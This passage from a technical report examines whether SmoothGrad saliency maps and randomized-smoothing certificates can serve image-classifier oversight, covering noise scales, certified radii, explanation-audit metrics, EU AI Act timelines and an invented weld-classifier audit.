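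Wang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 support this reading. When they attacked the maps directly, adversarial training improved the cosine distance but worsened the top-pixel score. Their analysis suggests that this is because a small perturbation raises the loss mainly through the slope of the loss and much less through its curvature, so adversarial training penalizes the slope strongly and the curvature only weakly. A training method can instead target the map itself, as Levine and colleagues' penalty does.

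### Who can retrain the model

An overseer often has to judge a finished model without the right or the means to retrain it. Even an overseer who could retrain it would then be explaining a different model. On ImageNette, the ordinary network was right 96.3% of the time and the adversarially trained one 70.8%, so on at least a quarter of the test images only the ordinary network was right. Maps of the retrained network cannot explain the ordinary network's predictions on those images. The same complaint is made against SmoothGrad, but it is more serious here because SmoothGrad at least uses the gradients of the model under review.

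Wang and colleagues accept that users can't always retrain a model, and in 2020 they proposed averaging as the alternative. In 2021 they proposed another method, which averages gradients along the straight line from the input to the nearest adversarial example and multiplies the result by the difference between those two points. On the ordinary ResNet-50, 54% of the map fell inside the object's box, about the same as with SmoothGrad and more than the plain gradient's 47%. The method adds no noise and uses only the original model, but the map depends on which adversarial example the search finds.

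Developers are in a better position because they can train a smooth model, release that same model, and explain it with a single gradient. The map then describes the model that people actually use. Training for smoothness lowers accuracy, though, and the loss ranged from slight for Levine and colleagues' small MNIST network to about 25 percentage points for adversarial training on ImageNette. A developer who trains for stable maps should also test them for faithfulness, because a network could keep a penalty on map changes low by producing nearly the same map for every image.

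## Whether one noise scale can serve both purposes

SmoothGrad maps typically use a σ between 0.1 and 0.2, just below the range of 0.25 to 1.0 used for certified ImageNet classifiers. One value, perhaps between 0.25 and 0.5, can serve both purposes only if the base classifier is accurate on noisy images and the user runs it on thousands of noisy copies of each image. With SmoothGrad's usual settings, a map may look good while any certificate from the same copies covers only changes smaller than the rounding error in a stored photograph.

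### Accuracy and radius at each noise scale

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ImageNet classifier for each noise scale. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, but larger noise certifies larger radii. The table compares their results with some of the highest since, reported in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius at least as large as the one in the first column.

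| Radius | σ, 2019 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ, 2025 | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.5 | 79% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 | 79% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 19% | 1.0 | 68% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.0 | 68% | 29% |

Cohen and colleagues print σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0. This is probably a misprint for 1.0, because 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.5 cannot certify more than 1.91. The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the true value behind the 74% could be from about 65% to 82%. The trade-off remains, since doubling σ lowers standard accuracy by 11 percentage points.

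### SmoothGrad's recommended settings

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the difference between an image's highest and lowest pixel values. For a photograph that runs from black to white, this means a σ of 0.1 to 0.2. They chose the range by eye from maps of five gazelle photographs, to balance sharpness against keeping the structure of the image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies and noted that the best scale depends on the image.

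The rule scales σ to the image's range of values, so a foggy photograph with values from 0.3 to 0.7 gets a σ of only 0.04 to 0.08. Cohen and colleagues also point out that larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels shrinks an image from 224 by 224 to 56 by 56 and cuts σ to a quarter, so a σ of 0.5 on the larger image does no more damage than 0.125 on the smaller one.

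### Models that have never seen noise

The same noise also affects two models differently if only one was trained on noisy images. In *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat the training noise and the smoothing noise as separate settings, and expect a classifier to do best when the two are close. Certified classifiers usually meet this condition, but SmoothGrad users usually start with a finished model that was trained without such noise.

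Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compared training with and without noise at σ = 0.5. For a vision transformer trained on clean ImageNet photographs, the correct class won a provable majority of the votes on 0.4% of images. With noise in training, the figure was 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 8.4% without noise in training and 63.4% with it.

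A σ of 0.5 is at least 2.5 times what SmoothGrad normally uses on such photographs, so these results don't show that an ordinary model fails at a σ of 0.15. Users can find out whether it does by checking the model's predictions on the noisy copies SmoothGrad generates.

Retraining a large model from scratch takes a lot of computation, so one alternative is to put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The certificate still holds because the denoiser and classifier together form another base classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues use a diffusion model that removes the noise in a single step. The model's output equals the original image plus σ times the error in its noise estimate, so mistakes tend to grow with σ. The researchers therefore search for noise that the denoiser and classifier together handle badly, and train the classifier on the resulting images. Compared with training on random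 noise, this raised certified accuracy from 68% to 74% at a radius of 0.5 and from 22% to 29% at 3.0.

Running the denoiser for more steps doesn't necessarily help. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), each extra step adds its own randomness, which makes the votes more variable.

In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) leave out the denoiser and fine-tune a small set of added parameters on noisy images. They certify over 61% of ImageNet images, about as many as with a diffusion denoiser, while training about a thousandth as many parameters.

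Both remedies could be used for maps, but they change what the map explains. With a denoiser, SmoothGrad gives the gradient of the denoiser and classifier combined, so a pixel may stand out because the denoiser uses it to restore its neighbours. Fine-tuning avoids this problem but produces a model that behaves differently from the original. Neither objection applies if a developer deploys the noise-trained model. A larger σ may then suit both purposes, and Kaur and colleagues' recognizable images at σ = 0.5 suggest this.

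### How many copies a certificate needs

Suppose all n noisy copies get the same class. If the true vote share were p, this would happen with probability pⁿ. At a permitted error of 0.001, a unanimous vote therefore proves only that the share is at least 0.001^(1/n), and the certified radius is at most

σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)).

| Unanimous copies | Proven vote share | Largest radius, in multiples of σ | Largest radius at σ = 0.15 |
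|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.871 | 1.13 | 0.170 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50 | 0.225 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46 | 0.369 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20 | 0.480 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81 | 0.572 |

With SmoothGrad's usual 50 noisy copies and σ = 0.15, the certified radius cannot exceed 0.17, however robust the model is. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes about 1,100 copies at σ = 0.2, about 16,000 at 0.15 and about 24 million at 0.1, even if the model classifies every copy the same way. Someone who wants useful certificates therefore has good reason to choose more noise than SmoothGrad needs.

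The limit can hide differences between models. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies language models that classify network traffic, using 200 copies of each input. For one model and dataset, the median certified radius was 0.456 at σ = 0.25, 0.913 at 0.5 and 1.826 at 1.0. These are the largest radii that 200 unanimous votes allow, so they reflect the number of copies and are a poor measure of how robust the model is.

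Extra noisy copies increase the radius less when the vote is divided. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) approximates the bound on the vote share with a normal distribution. With this approximation and σ = 0.15, an input with a vote share of 0.9 gets a radius of about 0.13 from 100 copies and 0.19 from 100,000.

The shortage of copies is worse for certified maps. With 50 copies, each entry of a rescaled map has an error of up to 0.395, which is far too imprecise for a proof even if the picture has visibly stopped changing.

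### Long noise and short guarantees

At σ = 0.15, the certified radius of Anani and colleagues' maps is 0.10, while the typical noise vector has a length of 58, nearly 600 times as long. The noise vector is this long because it combines noise from 150,528 values. Along the direction of any single perturbation, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15, and the certified radius is two-thirds of that.

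The gap still matters for explanations because the averaged map describes how the model behaves on images at a distance of about 58 from the original, while the guarantee covers only inputs within 0.10 of it.

A certified radius of 0.10 is small. Saving a resized photograph rounds its values to the usual 256 levels, which shifts each one by about 0.29 of a step (root mean square). By this report's own calculation, these shifts add up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44 over the whole image, so saving the photograph can move it well outside the certified region.

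The guarantee is even weaker against attackers who may change every pixel value slightly. If each value can move by 8 of the 255 steps, the ℓ2 length of the combined change can reach 12.2. To certify that distance with 100,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. Blum, Dick and colleagues warned of this problem in *Random Smoothing Might Be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020). The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The same problem applies to certificates for maps, as in Hu and colleagues' work on attention maps.

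### Classes that shrink

Large noise harms some classes more than others. Suppose a class occupies a band one unit wide in the space of images, with a second class on both sides. A noisy copy of an image in the middle of the band stays inside it 95% of the time at σ = 0.25, 68% at 0.5 and 38% at 1.0. So at σ = 1.0 the smoothed classifier never returns the first class, even for an image in the middle.

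*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) calls this the shrinking phenomenon. The shrinking is most severe for classes enclosed in many directions. With 150,528 dimensions and σ = 0.25, a ball-shaped class surrounded by one other class disappears if its radius is less than about 97.

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the effect on real classes a serious fairness issue. With classifiers trained with noise, accuracy on cats fell from 67% at σ = 0.12 to 22% at a larger scale, where accuracy on ships was still 68%. Average accuracy over all classes can hide such a loss.

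SmoothGrad has the same problem when σ is large. If smoothing has shrunk a class's decision region, the smoothed model may no longer predict the class the map is supposed to explain.

### Choosing the noise for each input

The best scale varies between images, so one could choose σ separately for each input. But an attacker who changes the input may then also change σ, while the usual proof compares two noise distributions of the same width. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some input-dependent methods may be unsound for this reason.

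In high dimensions, even a tiny change in σ between two inputs ruins the comparison of their votes under noise. SmoothGrad allows such changes because it sets σ from each image's range of values. At 15% noise, a 224 by 224 pixel image whose values span 0.6 gets a σ of 0.09. Its noise vectors have a typical length of about 34.9, and that length has a standard deviation of only 0.06. If an attacker widens the span by 1%, which may take a change to just one pixel, the typical length rises to 35.3. The two sets of noise vectors then hardly overlap, so votes on one input give almost no information about the other. Certifying a SmoothGrad map therefore requires fixing σ in absolute terms or controlling how it changes.

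Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, control the change by certifying the choice of σ as well:

1. A selector network, itself smoothed with Gaussian noise, votes for one of a few noise scales. The vote gives a radius within which the chosen scale cannot change.
2. The smoothed classifier uses that scale to predict a class, with a certified radius of its own.
3. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system, because σ stays constant within it.

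This takes about 60% longer than ordinary certification. The table compares their ImageNet results with those of the same kind of classifier and denoiser at a fixed noise scale.

| Certified radius | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1.0 | σ chosen per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 56% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 48% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 52% | 37% | 48% |
| 1.5 | 35% | 29% | 34% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 24% | 17% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 17% over another input-dependent method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5 did at least as well as the per-image system up to a radius of 1.5, even though only the per-image system had a fine-tuned classifier. The main benefit of choosing σ per image is that one system covers both small and large radii. The 0% in the last row is partly due to the number of copies. With 10,000 copies, a σ of 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.60, whereas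 about 220,000 unanimous copies would reach 2.0.

The argument in step 3 doesn't depend on the output being a class, so it would work equally well for a certified map. Training the selector would be harder, because there is no agreed measure of the best map. Sun and colleagues train theirs to prefer the scale with the largest certified radius, but a selector for maps trained for stability alone could favour scales that produce uninformative maps.

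Hase and colleagues let the selector choose any value of σ and limit its changes with median smoothing, which replaces the average of a continuous output with its median over noisy copies. If the input moves by D, the new median stays between the old output's percentiles

Φ(−D/σ) and Φ(D/σ).

They then take the smallest certified radius over all values of σ that the selector could return.

Median smoothing could be applied directly to the entries of a saliency map. At σ = 0.15 and D = 0.03, each pixel's median gradient would stay between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of its gradients across the original noisy copies. The gradients wouldn't need rescaling to lie between 0 and 1, and a few extreme values would have little effect. However, the guaranteed range would be wide wherever gradients vary a lot between copies, which is where people use SmoothGrad. With only 50 copies and a correction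 for 50,176 pixels, the range would cover nearly all of the sampled values. The median map is also not the gradient of a smoothed score.

### Faster certification

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images by sampling takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *RRISE* replaces most of the sampling with a second network that predicts the vote shares, then uses a separate set of inputs to correct for that network's errors. Zargarbashi and colleagues calibrate their proxy certificates in a similar way. Either approach could in principle test whether a map is stable, but this would first require computing full certificates for many maps.

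Lin and colleagues go further and run the network only once per image. Their method works as follows:

1. Approximate the network near the input by a linear function, so that Gaussian noise in the image becomes Gaussian noise in the class scores.
2. Replace the resulting spread of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1.
3. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution and count how often the predicted class comes first.
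4. Put a lower bound on that share into the usual formula for the radius.

This cuts the time per ImageNet image from 124 seconds to 11. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small low-cost computer, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with one network takes 1.4 seconds instead of 691. Lin and colleagues report 67% certified accuracy at radius 0 on ImageNet and 85% on CIFAR-10, without adding noise during training.

These certificates don't hold for the real smoothed classifier. When Lin and colleagues counted actual votes for a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the correct class had a provable majority on only 8.4% of images, so their method's certificates for 85% of images cannot all be valid. The linear approximation probably causes the error because it is accurate only for small changes, and noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 even on these small images. Their error bound covers the switch to the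 Dirichlet distribution but not the linear approximation.

The method would not help SmoothGrad either. A linear function has the same gradient at every noisy copy of the input, so the average would equal the raw gradient.

### Clipping and discarding noisy copies

Adding noise pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Software can clip those values to the valid range or discard the noisy copies that contain them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) explains when the certificate remains valid.

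Clipping doesn't invalidate the certificate, because it is a fixed step applied after the noise. But it can make SmoothGrad differ from the gradient of the smoothed score. Suppose the score is w times the value of one pixel, and that pixel is black. In about half of the noisy copies, the pixel falls below 0 and is clipped to 0, so brightening it slightly in the original image has no effect on those copies. The smoothed score therefore has a slope of w/2, but averaging the gradients at the clipped images gives w. To get the correct map, the software has to differentiate through the clipping step.

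Discarding copies is riskier because the share kept can change with the input. If one copy in ten is kept and the classifier assigns 90% of those to one class, only 9% of all copies were both kept and assigned to that class. Putting 0.9 into the usual formula can then give a certified radius that is too large.

Khilji and colleagues prove that the usual formula remains valid if the set of allowed inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two allowed inputs stays inside the set. The set of images with all values between 0 and 1 is convex, but discarding noisy samples that fall outside it is impractical because nearly all of them would be discarded. Even for a uniformly mid-grey image at σ = 0.15, the chance that all 150,528 values stay in range is about 10⁻⁵⁶.

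Filters that keep only confident predictions generally don't define a convex set. Khilji and colleagues tested such a filter on a published CIFAR-10 model at σ = 0.25. At a radius of 0.5, the usual formula gave a certified accuracy of 60%, whereas a valid calculation gave 32%. Ordinary smoothing without the filter certified 39%. They also attacked 128 images and confirmed 12 cases in which the predicted class changed within the radius given by the usual formula.

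For any fixed filter, their correction uses shares of all copies, including the discarded ones:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(sA) − Φ⁻¹(sB)).

Here sA is the share of all copies that survive and vote for the winner, and sB is the corresponding share for the runner-up.

This correction would also work for maps. Someone might reasonably want to average only over noisy copies that the model still assigns to the original class. Suppose 40% of copies keep that class, and a pixel ranks among the most important on 90% of those. Then 36% of all copies keep the class and rank the pixel among the most important, while 4% keep the class but rank it lower. At σ = 0.15, the valid radius for calling the pixel important is 0.10, whereas the usual formula would give 0.19.

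## What an overseer can conclude from a smoothed or certified explanation

A SmoothGrad map describes a smoothed model, so what an overseer can infer from it depends on which model people use. A certificate only limits how far the smoothed output can move when the input changes slightly, so it doesn't show which model is in use.

### Three ways to deploy and explain a model

Consider an invented classifier that inspects photographs of welds for defects. Its score for "defective" includes the term

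sin(±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x₄₀₀),

where the 400 pixel values lie in one corner of the photograph and the signs form a fixed, fine pattern. If the term starts at 0, shifting each value by one of the 255 steps between black and white, in the direction of its sign, raises it to 1. Nobody would see the change. Averaging the score over Gaussian noise multiplies the term and its gradient by exp(−200σ²). The table shows how much of the pattern's effect remains in the model people use and in the map an overseer sees.

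| Model in use | σ of the map | Effect left in the model | Effect left in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base classifier | 0.15 | 100% | 1% |
| Smoothed at σ = 0.15 | 0.15 | 1% | 1% |
| Smoothed at σ = 0.05 | 0.15 | 61% | 1% |
| Smoothed at σ = 0.25 | 0.10 | under 0.001% | 14% |

If the developer deploys the base classifier, the map barely shows a dependence that is fully present in the model. A certified prediction doesn't help, because it belongs to a smoothed classifier that nobody uses. A certified map can even falsely reassure an overseer. The one-step change to the corner has an ℓ2 length of 0.078, which is within the radius of 0.10 that Anani and colleagues certify for their maps at σ = 0.15. An attacker could therefore make this change and flip the deployed model's verdict, while the certificate guarantees that no important pixel on the map becomes unimportant. An overseer who compared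 the maps before and after would see no sign of the attack.

If the developer deploys the smoothed model and explains it at the same σ, the certificate covers the predictions that users receive. The map also describes the deployed model, provided that model averages the same soft score that SmoothGrad differentiates. If the model takes a vote instead, the map can highlight features that raise the network's confidence without changing any votes.

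Even an exact gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a score 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. A deletion test that sets the feature to 0 would find it, because the score would fall by 0.99. The gradient is only 0.034, and smoothing at σ = 0.15 raises it to 0.045, so the smoothed map would still show the feature as nearly irrelevant.

An explanation map can mislead if it is made with more or less noise than the deployed model uses. The variances of independent Gaussian noises add, so a map at σ = 0.15 describes a model deployed at σ = 0.05 after further smoothing at √(0.15² − 0.05²), or about 0.14. This extra smoothing can hide dependences that the deployed model still has. A map made with less noise than the deployed model can show dependences that the deployed model's smoothing has removed. This second mismatch is more likely for a certified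 classifier, because SmoothGrad's usual noise is below the scales that certified ImageNet classifiers use. Any certificate for the prediction depends on the deployment noise and any certificate for the map depends on the explanation noise, so both are guaranteed only within the smaller of the two radii.

### What the certificates assume

Certificates based on input noise cover a narrower range of cases than an overseer usually worries about. They assume that someone changes a single image by a small ℓ2 distance, that the model stays the same, and that the noise is random and has the stated scale.

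Tampering with an image fits these assumptions best. The overseer doesn't need the original image, because a certificate computed for the altered image covers every possible original within the radius. But the overseer needs to know that the alteration was small, and an attacker has no reason to keep it small.

Natural variation in images rarely stays within the certified radius of 0.10. Brightening a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 1% of the range from black to white moves it by an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9, which is 39 times that radius. Photographing the same object again under different light is a more relevant test, although it gives an average result rather than a worst-case guarantee.

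A certificate applies to one set of weights, so its guarantee no longer holds after retraining. The top-ranked pixels may also change, as they did between Ye and Farnia's two networks. An overseer therefore needs new maps and new certificates after each update.

A developer can get a favourable result by making many attempts and reporting only the best. If each certification run has a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying an output, repeating it 1,000 times gives up to a 63% chance of at least one false certificate. The developer could also try several noise scales, explanation methods or network layers and show only the most convincing map. To prevent this, the developer can commit to the model, the method and σ before the overseer chooses the images and the random seeds.

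Researchers have also altered models to make their explanations misleading, as Sarpong and Commey describe. Certificates based on input noise do not address this because they apply to a fixed model, so a misleading explanation map can be as stable as an accurate one.

### A single score for robustness and fidelity

Several proposals from 2026 aim to make audits of explanations more systematic. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties separately and then combines them.

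For robustness, they add Gaussian noise to the input, recompute the explanation and measure how far the importance scores have shifted:

R = 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and new scores.

This divergence measures how different two distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. For fidelity, they replace the k top-ranked features with their average values and compare the model's output f before and after:

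F = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|.

The Trust Score is αR + βF, where F is averaged over several values of k. The weights α and β add up to 1 and are both one half by default.

The case study used 253 records on food security in Madagascar, each with 83 features, to predict one of four levels of malnutrition. The audit covered 30 test records and used 10 noisy copies of each, with σ = 0.1.

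The fidelity formula is backwards. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret a value near 1 to mean that removing the top features shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction doesn't move. Explanations that highlight features the model ignores therefore score high. The last column below shows the Trust Score recalculated from their results with 1 − F in place of F. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees.

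| Model and explanation | R | F as published | Trust Score | Trust Score with 1 − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

For the neural network, the published score prefers LIME to SHAP, and the corrected score reverses the order.

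A combined score can also hide a trade-off. In the published scores, XGBoost with SHAP and the neural network with LIME are almost equal, although one is much more robust and the other has much higher fidelity. The correction separates that pair but puts the random forest with SHAP (0.55) close to XGBoost with LIME (0.52). SHAP's explanations of the forest are far steadier, but removing the top-ranked features shifts the prediction almost twice as much for XGBoost with LIME (38% against 20%).

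The highest robustness in the table may partly come from empty explanations. For some records, SHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model an importance of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues add a tiny constant to each entry to avoid dividing by zero, which makes all the features equally important. If the explanation is still empty when they add noise, the divergence is zero and the robustness is a perfect 1.

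XGBoost's fidelity was also the same whether they removed 3 features or 82. They attribute this to overconfidence. The model may instead rely on only a few features, and both methods may have found them, which would be a success. Removing three features at random would help distinguish these two possibilities.

### A reliability index with four axioms

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measure only reliability, by which they mean stability under ordinary changes rather than attacks. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) rests on four axioms:

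1. A small change to the input changes the explanation only slightly.
2. When two features become duplicates, merging them before computing the explanation has the same effect as merging them afterwards.
3. The score rises smoothly towards 1 as the change in the explanation shrinks to zero, for example between successive versions of a model.
4. A small shift in the data changes the average explanation only slightly.

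The index is

ERI = 1/(1 + Δ),

where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after a change. There are separate scores for noise, duplicate features, model updates, shifts in the data and changes over time.

On recordings of brain activity, integrated gradients had a Δ of 0.997 under noise and 0.024 over time, which give scores of 0.50 and 0.98. Explanations made of random importance values scored only 0.12 under noise but 0.996 over time, higher than integrated gradients. Averaging the scores for noise, duplicates, time and model updates gives 0.47 for the random explanations and 0.64 for integrated gradients. The average obscures how badly the random explanations fail under noise. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend reporting the lowest score alongside the average.

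An explanation that never changes scores 1 on every part of the index, so checking the lowest score won't detect it. In one test by Sengupta and colleagues, a constant explanation had a perfect score over time, while gradients multiplied by the input scored 0.21. But a simple model using the gradients' top features accounted for 87% of the variation in the outcome, while the constant explanation's top features accounted for none. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient and recommend pairing the index with a measure of usefulness.

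The published figures also need checking. One Δ is −0.29, which is impossible for a distance and would give an index above 1.

### Reporting the choices instead of scoring them

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist that doesn't produce a combined score. It has ten items:

1. the model and the exact output to explain
2. what counts as a feature, and how the software displays the map
3. the baseline for comparison
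4. what it means for a feature to be absent, or which perturbations the method uses
5. the path or sampling design
6. which mathematical axioms the method satisfies
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty
8. the result of a check that randomizes the model's weights or its training labels
9. at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability
10. known failure modes that could apply

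For SmoothGrad, the first two items on the checklist establish whether the map explains a logit or a probability, and whether the software took absolute values before or after averaging. The fourth covers the noise level σ. The eighth tests for maps that are stable because they contain no information about the model. The checklist also covers which model the explanation describes, but an overseer should check whether that is the model in use.

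For the seventh item, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) provides a way to tell how much of a ranking is due to chance. They run the same explanation method 50 times on the same input and compare the distributions of scores for each pair of features. The distance between two features is 0 if their distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if every pair among its top k features is at least a chosen distance apart. On a heart disease dataset with a random forest, SHAP was stable to at least the same depth as LIME for 74% of inputs, and LIME to at least the same depth as SHAP for 36%.

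If both spreads are Gaussian with the same standard deviation s, and their averages differ by D, the distance is

(2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), with z = D/(2s).

Suppose the average gradients of two pixels differ by 0.1, and each gradient has a standard deviation of 0.5 across noisy copies. With 50 copies per map, s is 0.071 and the distance is 0.68, so repeated SmoothGrad maps would often disagree about which pixel ranks higher. With 500 copies, the distance is 0.99. The distance measures only sampling randomness, so a misleading ranking can also be highly k-stable.

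### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its main requirements on high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that sorts job applications, scores people for credit or marks exams, as well as safety components of products.

Article 15 requires such systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate and declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The article does not specify a certified radius or a distance measure, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.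 A certificate from randomized smoothing could be useful evidence of robustness, provided the developer deploys the smoothed classifier.

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates are covered only if their design then changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component, so the weld classifier would count as one only if its provider intends it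 to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, not just to check quality for other reasons.

Article 13 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output. Article 86, as worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people significantly harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article mentions saliency maps. A list of stable pixels would probably not satisfy Article 86 by itself, because it doesn't show what role the system's output played in the decision.

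The date for Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus doesn't amend the article. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain how far anyone can rely on the Article 86 right before that date.

### Language models

Most of the evidence on smoothed explanations comes from image classifiers, and there is much less for language models. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of compute in very large models, and it isn't obvious whether the explanation should score parts of words, whole words or documents.

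The experiments on RoBERTa and GPT-2 Small described earlier don't fill this gap, because they used random deletions instead of Gaussian noise. They show that random sampling can test or stabilize some explanations of language models, but they don't show that SmoothGrad would give reliable explanations of a chatbot's answers.

For text, one can add Gaussian noise to the embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent each piece of text. A certificate then covers small changes to the embedding. Replacing one word with another moves the embedding by a fixed distance, so the certificate covers that replacement only if the distance is less than the certified radius. If the noise is added at a later layer, the certificate covers changes to that layer's activations (the numbers it passes on). Applying it to changes in the text also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers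 amplify those changes.

### An audit of one image classifier

Suppose the developer of the weld classifier deploys the base model and presents smoothed maps at σ = 0.15 as evidence that the model's predictions depend on the weld. An auditor tests the model on 1,000 photographs and certifies each pixel of the maps as important, unimportant or undecided, using the method of Anani and colleagues. The results below are invented, but the radius follows from the formulas.

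| What to report | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model in use | Base model; the smoothed model gives the same class on 970 photographs | On those 970, a map that explains a different verdict |
| Noise scale | σ = 0.15 for every photograph, fixed in advance | A σ chosen to improve individual maps |
| Samples | 1,000 noisy copies per photograph, with the auditor's seeds | A map selected from many lucky draws |
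| Certified radius | 0.10, at a threshold of τ = 0.75 | An important pixel becoming unimportant after a smaller ℓ2 change |
| Abstention rate | 30% of pixels undecided, 10% important, 60% unimportant | Unstable pixels passing as settled |
| Deletion test on the base model | Confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.50, or to 0.90 with the same shape moved elsewhere | A map with no bearing on the model in use |

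The meaning of the abstention rate depends on the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, a pixel needs about 824 votes to pass after the correction for 50,176 pixels. A pixel with a true vote share of 0.90 would almost always pass. Most undecided pixels are therefore close to the threshold or unstable, and not undecided only because there were too few samples.

The deletion test includes a moved copy of the same shape as a control, because removing any pixels can confuse a network.

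The results so far support the developer's claim that the model uses the weld. They don't show that it uses nothing else, because the deletion test only removed pixels that the map had marked as important. The auditor therefore recomputes the map at several noise scales and measures the share of each map's total brightness that falls in the corner with the fine pattern.

| σ | Share of the map in the corner |
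|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 40% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.10 | 8% |
| 0.15 | 1% |

Such a steep fall shows that the choice of σ matters. The score may have tiny ripples as the corner's pixels change, which never affect a verdict, or the model may really depend on the corner in a way that smoothing hides. To test this, the auditor shifts each pixel value in the corner by 1/255 of its range, in the direction given by the raw gradient, and runs the base model again. If no verdict changes, ripples become the more likely explanation, although other changes to the corner could still matter.

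Suppose instead that the verdict changes on 60 of the 1,000 photographs, even though the certified maps mark the corner as unimportant. The certificates are still valid, because they concern the smoothed maps, but the developer's conclusion about the deployed model is wrong. The developer could deploy the smoothed model at σ = 0.15, which would cut the pattern's effect on the score to 1%. The auditor would then have to measure that model's accuracy and repeat the deletion test on it.
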